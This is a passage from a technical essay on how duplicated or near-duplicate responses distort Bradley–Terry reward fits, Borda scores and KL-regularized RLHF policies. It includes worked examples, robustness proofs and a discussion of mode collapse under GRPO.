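Teaming by exact clones needs a different population. Suppose 35% of annotators rank three responses a > d > c, 20% rank them d > c > a, 40% rank them c > a > d and 5% rank them a > c > d, and everyone always picks the response they rank higher. Then c beats a in 60% of comparisons, d beats c in 55%, and a beats d in 80%. The scores are 1.70 for a, 1.55 for c and 1.25 for d. Each clone of c adds 0.40 to a, 0.50 to c and 0.55 to d. Response c takes first place after two clones and ties with d after six. After seven, d is first, so someone trying to promote c by adding clones could add too many (own arithmetic).

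Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014), in *Cloning in Elections*, prove that this window exists in Borda elections generally. In their model, voters rank a candidate's clones next to each other, but the person adding the clones can't control their order. With an even number of voters, a candidate can guarantee a win by cloning itself only if some number of clones is large enough for it to catch every rival that is ahead, and small enough that no rival that beats it head to head catches up. It can catch only rivals that it beats head to head. In the worst case for the candidate, half the voters rank the clones in one order and half in the reverse order, so every clone wins half of its comparisons with the others, as an exact clone would.

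### A response that beats every other can still lose first place

The flips so far all involve cycles, but clones can also cause a flip when there is a clear majority favourite, as an example from Elkind and colleagues shows. Three voters rank four candidates a > c > b > d, and one voter ranks them d > c > b > a. Candidate a beats each of the others by three votes to one. The Borda scores are 9 for a, 8 for c, 4 for b and 3 for d.

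Adding two clones of b gives the election three versions of it. Each clone adds four points to c's score, because all four voters rank c above b, but only three to a's, because only three voters rank a above b. c finishes with 16 points and a with 15, however the voters order the versions of b. Cloning c instead would not reliably have put c ahead of a, because a gains three points from each clone of c while c and its clones gain an average of two.

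There is a limit on how fast a lead like a's can shrink. Elkind and colleagues show that each added clone, whichever candidate it copies, reduces a's lead over c by at most one point for each voter who prefers c to a. In terms of win probabilities, b needs at least

$$\frac{S(a) - S(b)}{P(b \succ a)}$$

clones to draw level with a. The same bound holds for exact clones when each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model, because P(b≻c) can then exceed P(a≻c) by at most P(b≻a) (own derivation). If only 1% of annotators' choices favour b over a and a leads by half a point, b needs at least 50 clones. Near-unanimous preferences are therefore hard to reverse in a small pool, but a 75–25 preference may not take much.

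In this example, majority-only labels would have kept *a* in first place. A response that beats every other by a majority gets a full point against each of them and each of their clones, so nothing can overtake it. In the three-type population, the same labels made the flip larger. They therefore help only when one response beats all the others, and they protect only that response's place at the top.

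Making a particular response win may require cloning several different responses, because clones that help it against one rival may do nothing against another. Elkind and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest set of clones is NP-hard in general when cloning costs differ between candidates, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. This difficulty gives little protection in preference training, because a prompt with a handful of distinct answers produces only a handful of inequalities to check.

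### Clones that always lose to the original

Unlike an exact clone, a ranked clone can help a response against a rival that beats it, because the response may win nearly every comparison with the clone.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example in which five annotators rank red, green and blue. Two rank them R > G > B, and three rank them B > R > G. *Jackpot!* uses the example to show that Bradley–Terry training violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. G is immediately below R in every ranking, so it is also a ranked clone of R.

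Without G, B beats R in three of five comparisons and leads by 1.1 to 0.9. Adding G gives R a full point, because all five annotators prefer R to G, but gives B only 0.6. R now leads B by 1.9 to 1.7, with G at 0.9, even though the annotators still prefer B to R by three to two. In the unpenalized fit, B's reward is 0.41 above R's without G and 0.31 below it with G (own arithmetic).

If developers add an exact clone of R to the original pair instead of G, R scores 1.4 and B scores 1.7. Each further clone widens B's lead by 0.1, because it adds 0.5 to R's score and 0.6 to B's. If G is already in the pool and R is ahead, adding three exact clones of R puts B back in front, 3.5 to 3.4 (own arithmetic).

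Suppose annotators pick R over G with probability w, and B still beats G 60% of the time. A single copy puts R ahead of B only if w is above 80%. With enough copies, any w above 60% does so (own arithmetic). The typo that lowers an answer's reward by 0.1 would not put R ahead under Bradley–Terry choice, because the clean version wins only 52.5% of comparisons with the typo version.

The R, G, B result looks less likely for ordinary paraphrases, because Halpern and colleagues expect annotators to have only minor, idiosyncratic preferences among variants of the same answer, which would put win rates between them close to 50%. Under Bradley–Terry choice, R's reward would have to be at least 1.39 higher than G's for R to beat G 80% of the time. G would also have to do about as well as R against B, which requires most annotators to see a much bigger difference between R and B than between R and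 G. A copy with an obvious formatting error might meet these conditions on a topic where people have strong opposing views.

Under strict choice, adding clones can reverse almost any lead. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), candidate a beats b by 62 points to 38 under the Borda count. Adding a clone of b that every voter ranks just below b changes the scores to 124 for a, 138 for b and 38 for the clone. A lemma in the same paper shows that enough such clones will make b the winner whatever the size of a's lead, as long as at least one voter prefers b to a. If annotators prefer a by 90 to 10, nine such clones are enough, and if they prefer a by 99 to 1, it takes 99 (own arithmetic). Exact clones of b would not change the winner in either case.

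### Pairs that no exact clone can reverse

Some pairs of responses keep their order whatever developers duplicate. Let n_y be the number of copies of each distinct response y in the pool, including a and b. The lead of a over b is then

$$S(a) - S(b) = \sum_y n_y\,\big[P(a \succ y) - P(b \succ y)\big].$$

Suppose a's win probability is at least as high as b's against every response in the pool, and strictly higher against at least one. No bracket is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive however many copies each response has. If each response has its own reward, a's fitted reward therefore stays above b's under any exact cloning (own derivation).

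The condition is also necessary. If b does better than a against even one response c, the bracket for c is negative, and enough clones of c will make the whole sum negative. So you can check whether the ranking of a and b is vulnerable by comparing their rows in the table of win probabilities, including each response's 1/2 against itself. Doing this reliably with real data requires accurate win rates for every pair, which most preference datasets don't have.

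None of the pairs in the three-type population is safe:

- a and b: b does better against c, with 64% to a's 45%.
- b and c: c does better against a, with 55% to b's 36%.
- a and c: c does better against a, with 55% to the 50% that a gets against itself.

By contrast, every pair is safe in the earlier population with four kinds of annotators. Response a wins against a, b and c with probabilities of 50%, 60% and 90%, respectively; b with 40%, 50% and 70%; and c with 10%, 30% and 50%. Safety guarantees the order of two rewards but not the distance between them, which is why clones of c more than doubled the reward gap between a and b there without changing the ranking.

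Two responses with unequal true rewards also cannot flip when a single Bradley–Terry model generates the data, because the response with the higher reward does better against every opponent. The same is true if annotators share the same values but make normally distributed errors. Flips between the neighbours of exact clones therefore require a more specific kind of misfit than changes in the reward gaps do, in which annotators' choices favour a against some opponents and b against others.

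A unanimous preference is safe if each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model. If annotator i has a higher reward for a than for b, then σ(r_i(a) − r_i(y)) is greater than σ(r_i(b) − r_i(y)) for every y. When this is true of every annotator, it is true of the averages. Annotators who strictly follow a ranking give the same result, because anyone who ranks a above b will pick a over every response that they would pick b over. (Their win probabilities against some y may be equal, but a beats b every time, which provides the strict inequality.)

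The argument holds only if each annotator is consistent. If everyone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, all three responses have the same score despite the unanimous preference for a over b, and adding one clone of c puts b a full point ahead of a (own arithmetic).

When voters rank clones against each other, only a unanimous preference is safe from reversal by cloning. Elkind and colleagues prove that cloning can make a losing candidate win a Borda election, for at least one ordering of the clones, exactly when no rival is unanimously preferred to that candidate. So copies that consistently lose to their original may still reverse a 60–40 preference that exact clones could not.

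When responses share parameters, adding a clone can flip a ranking even if all annotators agree on it. Suppose the reward model can use only the length of a response, so that r(x) = θ × length, and a, b and c have 200, 100 and 190 words. Every annotator ranks them a > b > c and always picks accordingly. Two of the three comparisons favour the longer response, so the fit gives length a positive weight, and a's reward is 0.22 higher than b's. Adding an exact clone of c makes c's comparisons with a and b count twice. b's win over the much longer c affects the fit more than a's win over the slightly shorter c, because the difference in length is larger. The weight on length becomes negative, and b's reward is now 0.46 higher than a's, although every annotator prefers a (own arithmetic).

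A one-feature reward is much simpler than a neural network, but Halpern and colleagues explain that the mechanism is more general. A model with shared parameters must use one set of weights for all comparisons, so if many comparisons pull strongly in one direction, the model may fit those and misrank a unanimous pair. They report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the known failures of unanimity from linear rewards to richer classes of reward function. Clones add to the risk by multiplying the comparisons that pull in one direction.

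## Proofs for responses that are similar rather than identical

The proofs and examples so far concern exact and ranked clones. An approximate clone, such as a paraphrase, can have a different fitted reward from the original, and its effect on the other responses might shrink as its wording gets closer to the original's.

### The definition of robustness

Procaccia and colleagues represent each response as a point in space, for instance by its embedding. Take a pool M and add a response x′ within distance ε of some x in M. Write r̂ for the rewards fitted before the addition and r̂′ for those fitted after it. A training procedure is robust to approximate clones if, for every pool M and every tolerance δ > 0, some ε > 0 is small enough to guarantee

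$$|\hat r'(x) - \hat r'(x')| \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\hat r'(z) - \hat r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \in M.$$

The first condition is that the near-copy and its original get nearly the same reward. The second is that adding the near-copy hardly changes the rewards of the responses already in the pool.

The definition covers only representative data, which include a win rate for every pair. Proving that a procedure is robust also requires a Lipschitz assumption, which sets the limit K on how fast annotators' rewards can change with distance. Without such a limit, a nearby response could be much better or worse than the original, and the fit should then change.

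In this definition, ε may depend on the pool, so a copy may have to be much closer in a crowded pool than in a sparse one. Halpern and colleagues restate the definition with a single ε that must work for every pool, which is a stronger requirement. The published proof covers only the weaker version, because the constants in the proof depend on the pool.

### Why a closer copy does no less harm

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard penalized fit is not robust. Their proof uses the three-type population, in which adding a clone of c moves b ahead of a, and places the clone at distance zero from c. That distance is within every ε, so this one example is enough to prove the result.

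Near-copies can cause the same failure as exact clones. As long as the fit has a finite solution, the fitted rewards change continuously with the win probabilities, so as a near-copy approaches c, the rewards approach those of the fit with an exact clone, not those of the fit without the copy. Suppose every annotator in the three-type population values the copy at 0.1 less than c. In the unpenalized fit, the copy's reward is 0.06 below c's, and b is 0.10 ahead of a. If annotators value the copy at 0.01 less, its reward is 0.006 below c's, and b is still 0.10 ahead (own arithmetic). Without the copy, a was ahead of b by 0.12.

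The standard fit meets the first condition because the difference between the two versions of c shrinks as they get closer. It fails the second because a and b still have half of their comparisons against c's class, instead of a third.

### A bound on the gap between near-copies

The win-rate equation shows how far apart the rewards of two similar responses can be. Suppose the win probabilities of x and x′ differ by at most η against every response in the pool, including x and x′. Their Borda scores are averages of these probabilities, so the scores also differ by at most η.

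Each Borda score equals f(r(x)), where f(t) = Σ D(y)σ(t − r(y)). The slope of f is an average of slopes of the logistic curve, σ′(t − r(y)). Let R be the largest gap between any two fitted rewards. For t between r(x) and r(x′), every t − r(y) lies between −R and R, and over that range the logistic curve is flattest at the ends. The slope of f is therefore at least σ′(R), and

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{\sigma'(R)}, \qquad \sigma'(R) = \sigma(R)\,\big(1 - \sigma(R)\big).$$

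If η is one percentage point, the two rewards differ by at most 0.05 when R = 1, 0.10 when R = 2, 0.22 when R = 3 and 1.5 when R = 5 (own derivation and arithmetic).

The last figure is pessimistic because the bound treats every opponent as if it were at the far end of the range. The two copies are also compared with each other, where the logistic curve is steep. If q is their combined share of the comparison distribution and g is the gap between their rewards, those comparisons alone contribute q(σ(g) − ½) to the difference in Borda scores. Hence σ(g) ≤ ½ + η/q, whatever the other rewards are. With η at one percentage point and q = 0.2, the gap is at most 0.20, even if the rewards span 5 or more (own derivation).

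Under the assumptions of Procaccia and colleagues, each annotator's rewards for the two responses differ by at most Kε. The logistic curve's slope is at most 1/4, so η is at most Kε/4, which shrinks as the responses get closer. Both bounds concern only the gap between x and x′, so they don't limit how far the copy moves the rewards of other responses.

### Similar wording does not guarantee similar win rates

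A typo may barely change the embedding of an answer, but if annotators always notice it and prefer the clean version, the near-copy is a ranked clone, and the comparison between the two versions makes η equal to 1/2. In a pool of four equally sampled responses, the clean version's Borda score is 0.25 higher than the typo version's, no matter how small the typo is.

The Lipschitz assumption can accommodate a milder version of this, but only with a large constant K. Suppose a typo moves the embedding by 0.01 and annotators choose the clean version 95% of the time. If annotators share the same values and choose according to Bradley–Terry, the reward gap must be 2.94, so K must be at least 294 (own arithmetic). With K that large, the Lipschitz bound keeps η small only for copies much closer than 0.01, and few real edits may be that small. If annotators always choose the response they prefer,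 no K is large enough, because even the smallest difference moves the win rate from 50% to 100%.

Some small edits also matter a great deal. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in medical advice adds one character, and a good annotator should strongly prefer the correct dose. The fitted rewards for the two responses should then differ, so treating them as clones would be a mistake.

### Weighting responses by the space they represent

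If the clone class's extra share of the comparisons causes the failure, holding that share steady should prevent it. Procaccia and colleagues test this with a modified likelihood in which every response has a weight w. They imagine a space S of all possible responses and assign each point in it to the nearest response in the pool. The regions this creates are called Voronoi cells, and a response's weight is its cell's share of the total volume. The fit then minimizes

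$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma(r(x) - r(y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2.$$

In their illustration, S is a unit square with responses at three of its corners, and the response at (1, 1) has a weight of 37.5%. Adding a near-copy at (0.9, 1) raises the pair's combined weight to 42.0%. At a distance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the combined weight would be 38.0% (own arithmetic). If all responses were weighted equally, adding the copy would raise the combined weight from 33% to 50% at any distance.

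Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust, with rewards moving by O(√ε). The near-copy slightly changes the other responses' weights, splits the original's weight and has slightly different win probabilities. Splitting the weight is harmless, as with exact clones, and the other two changes alter the loss by O(ε). The square root arises because a convex loss is flat near its minimum, so a small change in the loss can move the minimum further. The preprint's proof has a gap at its last step, where it uses the smallest weight in the pool before the copy arrives. The smallest weight afterwards can be close to zero: in the square, the original keeps only 2.5%. Working from the win-rate equations avoids this problem and gives a sharper result. No existing reward moves by more than

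$$\frac{2\mu + \eta}{\lambda},$$

where μ is the class mass that the clone class gains (own derivation). With Voronoi weights, μ and η both shrink in proportion to ε, so the movement is O(ε). The same bound holds for equal weights when both the loss and the penalty are averaged, but then μ stays at 1/6 for a pool of three, however close the copy is. The bound is loose when λ is small.

Procaccia and colleagues also found the weighted fit more stable in a test on descriptions of Paris. But its rewards depend on the geometry. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, metric and reference space, so developers still have to decide when two responses count as close. Doubling the height of S in the illustration raises the weight of the response at (1, 1) from 37.5% to 68.8%, although no response has moved (own arithmetic). This changes the mix of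 opponents just as adding clones would. A response far from all the others, perhaps an off-topic one, can also get a large weight. Two answers that people value equally still count as separate responses if their embeddings are far apart.

### When responses share parameters

So far, each response has had its own reward, and with consistent annotators the fitted rewards always preserve a unanimous preference. This can fail when the reward is a function of features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are linear in a fixed embedding, as when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. It proves that fitting such a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of other convex losses, can reverse a pair on which every annotator agrees. The reversal comes from minimizing the loss, since a linear reward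 with any single annotator's own weights would respect the unanimous preference.

Their proof takes three responses and adds a near-copy of each. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that one near-copy is enough. Suppose an answer has two features, length and accuracy, with response a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Two thirds of annotators value both features equally, so they rank a > b > c. The remaining third care only about brevity and rank c > b > a. Now add c′, a near-copy of c that is very slightly shorter and whose gain in accuracy is one and a half times its loss in length. Everyone prefers c′ to c. As c′ approaches c, the fitted weights approach 0.36 for length and 0.17 for accuracy (own arithmetic). The loss in length then lowers the reward of c′ by more than the gain in accuracy raises it, so c′ has a lower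 reward than c.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain this with the idea of a budget. When annotators disagree about a comparison, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, which limits how large the weights can get. Comparisons that point in common directions, or between responses that are far apart, have the most influence on how the fit uses this budget. Annotators agree unanimously on the comparison between c′ and c, but the two are so close together that ordering them correctly barely reduces the loss. An explicit limit on the size of the weights can have the same effect even with a single annotator.

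Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, for suitable limits on the size of the parameters. The number of responses in their counterexamples grows with the model's flexibility, from 4 for a linear reward to 8 for a quadratic and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. For the networks, it is 27 at width 2 and 1,683 at width 10 (own arithmetic from their formulas). A large reward model has far more capacity than it needs for the responses to one prompt, but it has to fit many prompts at once and usually learns its embedding too. These theorems therefore don't show how often trained reward models reverse unanimous pairs.

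In all of these proofs, the reversed pair is a response and its own near-copy. The reward gap between them shrinks as they become more similar, so reversing their order would have little effect on a policy unless β were extremely small. A reversal would matter more if adding a clone overturned a unanimous preference between two clearly different responses that were already present. There appears to be no published example of this.

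It can happen, though, because clones change the weights on the features. With the same annotators and the original pool of a, b and c, the fitted weights are 0.47 for length and 0 for accuracy. An exact clone of c changes them to 0.36 and 0.17. Every annotator prefers response d at (0, 3) to response e at (1, 0), neither of which is in the comparison data. The fit without the clone puts e ahead by 0.47, while the fit with it puts d ahead by 0.14, so here the clone corrects a mistake. If developers then duplicate a and b as well, the pool has two copies of everything, the weights return to 0.47 and 0, and e is ahead again (own arithmetic). The clones of a and b have reversed a unanimous preference, even though every annotator's values are linear in the features. The earlier example with a reward based only on length also reversed a unanimous preference, for a pair within the data, but its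 annotators' preferences could not be expressed in terms of length.

With shared parameters, adding a clone can change the rewards of texts that no annotator has compared, including texts unlike the one the clone copies. Sharing parameters helps with the first robustness condition, because a smooth function gives nearby inputs similar rewards, but it does not generally help with the second.

Ge and colleagues prove that any method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair and produces a linear ranking will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Changing which comparisons people make is more promising than keeping only majority verdicts. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity when the differences between compared responses are equally long and point uniformly in all directions. For the logistic loss, the fitted weights then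 point along the average of the annotators' own directions (own derivation), so they correctly order any pair on which all annotators agree. Near-duplicates move a dataset away from this ideal because they repeat the same directions when compared with other responses and add very short differences when compared with each other.

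## Proofs about the regularized policy: how probability is shared among clones

Users never see a fitted reward, only responses from the policy that developers train on it. A clone can change that policy by changing the fitted rewards or by changing how much probability the reference policy gives the cloned answer. Both effects have exact formulas if each response has its own probability and training reaches the best possible policy.

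### The optimal policy

Write J(π) for the RLHF objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. The policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

To check this, take logarithms, which gives log π\*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL(π‖π\*) and multiplying by β gives an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

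$$\beta \log Z - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term β log Z doesn't depend on π. The right-hand side is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy, and every other policy scores lower than π\* by β times its divergence from π\*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

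When we compare two responses, Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\; e^{(r(x) - r(y))/\beta}.$$

The rewards therefore determine how much training multiplies each response's probability. Halpern and colleagues note that a response with a higher Borda score gets a larger multiplier. It can still end up less likely than a lower-scoring response if the reference policy rarely produced it.

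### Adding up a clone class

For a clone class C with reference mass π_ref(C), summing the formula over the class gives

$$\pi^*(C) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)\,\frac{M_C}{Z}, \qquad M_C = \sum_{y \in C} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

M_C is the average of e^{r/β} over the class, with each wording weighted by how often the reference policy uses it.

If all the clones have the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. If the reference policy writes "Blot the stain" three times as often as "Dab at the wine", the optimal policy does too, for any β. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this behaviour a filter. They study training in which a program accepts or rejects each answer. At the optimum, such training changes the total probability of the accepted answers but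 not their proportions.

The odds of the class against all other responses are

$$\frac{\pi^*(C)}{1 - \pi^*(C)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)}{1 - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)} \cdot \frac{M_C}{M_{\mathrm{rest}}},$$

where M_rest is the same average over everything outside C (own derivation). The number of clones doesn't appear in this formula. It can matter only through the reference mass or the rewards.

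*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which is about image generators, gives the case where correct outputs have a reward of 1 and all others 0. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct image by e^{1/β}, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. For rewards that vary within each class, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give a lower bound. If every response in one class has a reward at least Δ above every response in another, the odds between the classes rise by a factor of at least e^{Δ/β}. (They use β for the inverse, so this is a conversion.)

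*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a covariance formula that applies to any property of a response. Applied to membership in C, the formula implies that training raises the class's probability exactly when M_C exceeds the reference policy's average of e^{r/β} over all responses.

### Whether a copy brings its own reference probability

Suppose a response c has a reference probability of 1/3 and developers add a clone c′. If the two split c's probability equally, each has 1/6 and their combined reference probability is still 1/3. If rewards also stay fixed, the regularized policy gives the pair the same total probability it gave c alone, and the probabilities of the other responses don't change.

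If the reference policy is instead uniform over the responses in the pool, adding c′ raises the class mass from 1/3 to 1/2 and doubles the class's odds. With rewards fixed, n copies under a uniform reference together have n times the odds of a single copy. Raising c's reward by β log n would have the same effect. At β = 0.1, this increase is only 0.07 for two copies and 0.23 for ten (own arithmetic), so when β is small, a modest change in reward can outweigh a lot of duplication in the reference policy.

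Sharing is the better description when developers add a paraphrase only to the comparison data. Extra mass fits better when they also fine-tune the reference model on many rewordings of the answer, or when a system chooses from a fixed list of candidates that contains duplicates. Word-for-word copies don't split probability, because a language model has only one probability for a given text, although including the text more often in fine-tuning can raise that probability.

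In the population with three types of annotators, adding one clone of c raises b's fitted reward from 0.12 below a's to 0.10 above it. The table shows the optimal policy's probabilities for a, b and c, in order. After cloning, the last figure is the total for c and its clone (my arithmetic, from the unpenalized rewards).

| β | Before cloning | After, copies share c's reference mass | After, all four have equal reference mass |
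|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.29 | 0.34, 0.37, 0.29 | 0.26, 0.29, 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.72, 0.22, 0.06 | 0.25, 0.68, 0.07 | 0.24, 0.64, 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |

At β = 0.1, the clone divides the odds of a against b by nine under both conventions. The convention only affects c's class, whose odds are twice as high when the clone adds its own mass. At β = 1, this doubling is the largest effect in the table, and c's class becomes the most likely of the three although c has the lowest reward. At β = 0.01, the policy nearly always produces the response with the highest reward, so the flip between a and b changes almost every output.

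Reference mass can also reverse the effect of cloning on the cloned answer's probability. In this population, adding four clones of a puts c's fitted reward 0.01 above a's. At β = 0.1, if the five copies of a share its original reference mass, a's probability falls from 0.72 to 0.47, and c leads with 0.52. If each copy adds its own mass, a's probability rises to 0.82 (own arithmetic), even though its fitted reward is below c's.

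### How small reward gaps concentrate probability

Clones rarely have exactly equal fitted rewards. A reward gap of ε multiplies the ratio of two clones' probabilities by e^{ε/β}. If a typo lowers an answer's fitted reward by 0.1, the probability of the clean version relative to the typo version is multiplied by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.01.

So whether a reward gap is small depends on β. Procaccia and colleagues define robustness to approximate clones as keeping every existing reward within a tolerance δ of its old value. If one reward rises and another falls, the odds between those two responses can still change by a factor of up to e^{2δ/β}. With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that factor is 2.7 (own derivation). A guarantee about rewards therefore keeps the policy's odds close to their old values only if δ is well below β.

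Sampling noise alone can produce gaps of this size. Suppose annotators value two wordings equally and compare them 100 times, and nothing else in the data bears on the difference. The win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the fitted reward gap has a standard error of 0.2. At β = 0.1, a gap of one standard error makes one wording about seven times as likely as the other if the reference policy gives them equal probability. In roughly one dataset out of four, one wording would be at least ten times as likely as the other. Reducing the one-standard-error factor to 1.1 would take about 44,000 comparisons (own arithmetic).

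Comparisons with other responses reduce the noise. If each wording also has 100 comparisons with each of nine other evenly matched responses, the standard error falls to 0.085 and the factor to 2.3. Keeping only the majority choice makes the estimate worse. Unless the 100 choices split exactly 50–50, which happens 8% of the time, one wording then always beats the other in the data, and an unpenalized fit with no other data gives no finite estimate of the gap (own arithmetic). A neural reward model will tend to give similar texts similar scores, which should shrink these gaps, though how much depends on the network.

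Noise in the rewards can also raise a class's total, M_C. Because e^{r/β} curves upwards, a wording whose reward is too high adds more to M_C than one whose reward is too low by the same amount removes. If an answer has many wordings with independent, normally distributed reward errors of standard deviation s, M_C is about e^{s²/(2β²)} times its error-free value. With s = 0.14 and β = 0.1, this factor is 2.7, even if the wordings share a fixed reference mass. If an answer has only one wording, the error is as likely to lower M_C as to raise it (own derivation). A noisy reward model therefore favours answers with many wordings, for reasons unrelated to what annotators prefer.

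A different penalty would make the policy less sensitive to small gaps. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which reverses the order of the two policies. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Clones with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. If two equally likely copies are the only responses and their rewards differ by 0.2, the better one becomes 4.2 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, compared with 7.4 under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, the ratio is 40 instead of about 490 million (own arithmetic).

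*All Work And No Play* proves that even under forward KL, the best strategy takes nearly all the probability once its reward lead is large enough relative to β. Its bound guarantees that a strategy with half the reference probability reaches 99% once its lead is 50β. Under the usual reverse KL penalty, a lead of 4.6β is enough (own arithmetic).

### What happens during training

These formulas describe the best policy, which training may not reach. A policy can give each class the right total probability but put all of one class's share, p, on a single one of its n equally likely, equally rewarded copies. By the identity for J, such a policy falls short of the optimum by β p log n, which is at most 0.07 reward units with β = 0.1 and two copies (own derivation). The objective therefore favours keeping both copies only slightly, and other effects in training can easily outweigh this.

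*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes one such force in reasoning models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model generates K responses to a prompt. To calculate each response's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then makes responses with positive advantages more likely. The paper analyses GRPO with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, and no KL penalty.

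Without the penalty, every policy that produces only correct answers is equally good, so the objective does not favor an even split over putting all the probability on one answer. Lochab and colleagues prove that training still tends to concentrate probability. A correct answer with probability π appears on average Kπ times in a group of K responses, and each appearance raises its probability. For two correct answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in log(π₁/π₂) is proportional to π₁ − π₂, so the more probable answer's lead grows on average. An answer whose probability is far below 1/K hardly ever appears in a group, and it loses probability as the others gain.

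An experiment tested the mechanism on a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, using five random seeds for each of three starting points. When the probabilities of the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1 or 1.5:1.2:1, the policy concentrated on the initially most likely one in every run. When the three started out equal, the policy still concentrated on one of them in all five runs, but chance differences in the early samples determined which one. It concentrated on one output in three runs and on each of the other two once.

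The average drift is weaker than these runs might suggest. Li and colleagues calculate that, under exact gradient steps, it is proportional to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V), where V is the total probability of rewarded answers, so it fades as V approaches 1. Suppose two equally rewarded wordings start at 26% and 24% and a wrong answer has the remaining 50%. By the time exact gradient steps have cut the wrong answer to 1%, the split between the two wordings has moved only from 52:48 to about 59:41 (own derivation). From an equal start, these steps wouldn't change the split at all, so the collapse in those five runs came from sampling noise, which the updates amplified.

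In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) make the stronger claim that maximizing expected reward makes collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal. Their theorem gives the rate of change of log(π₁/π₂) as π₁a₁ − π₂a₂, where πᵢ is outcome i's probability and aᵢ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average. If every possible outcome has the same reward, both advantages are zero and the ratio stays constant, so equally good answers drift apart in probability only if some possible answers are worse. The theorem also assumes that expected reward is the whole objective. With a KL penalty, the objective has a unique optimum at which equally rewarded answers keep their reference ratio. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes collapse but think it needs careful tuning. This is plausible because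 the objective falls so little when a class collapses.

They also tested GRPO on a grid with several equally rewarded regions. In two dimensions, the policy put most of its probability on one region despite a bonus for randomness. Their correction, which divides each outcome's reward by its estimated probability, spread the policy across all the regions. It cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003 in two dimensions, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in four.

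Researchers also disagree about whether the KL divergence itself causes collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to the form of divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes, which tends to favour covering one peak of a target distribution well over covering all of them. But a policy flexible enough to match π\* reaches the minimum only by matching it, including the ratios between clones, so this explanation holds only if the policy can't represent π\* or training stops early. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that π\* is itself often concentrated, for instance when β is small or when the rewards are equal. Both cases follow from the formula for π\*, because a small β magnifies reward gaps, and equal rewards preserve any imbalance in the reference policy, so that a wording that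 starts at 1% of its class stays at 1%.

The other prompts in the training data can also affect which of two equally rewarded answers gains probability. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. Before this training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the model's accepted answers. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, that share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, it averaged 16.0% at the end of training, but results varied so much between runs that the increase may not be real. When each problem had its own parameters, the share no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. This suggests that a stock phrase rewarded on many prompts could displace an equally good wording that suits only one of them.

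### What changes when rewards come from preferences

A checker gives all correct answers the same reward, and adding another correct answer doesn't change the rewards of the rest. When rewards are fitted to preferences, adding a clone can change the rewards of other responses, and two equally good wordings will almost always have slightly different scores. If label noise makes the optimal policy favour one wording seven to one, then a trained model that strongly favours that wording is not evidence of a problem in the training dynamics.

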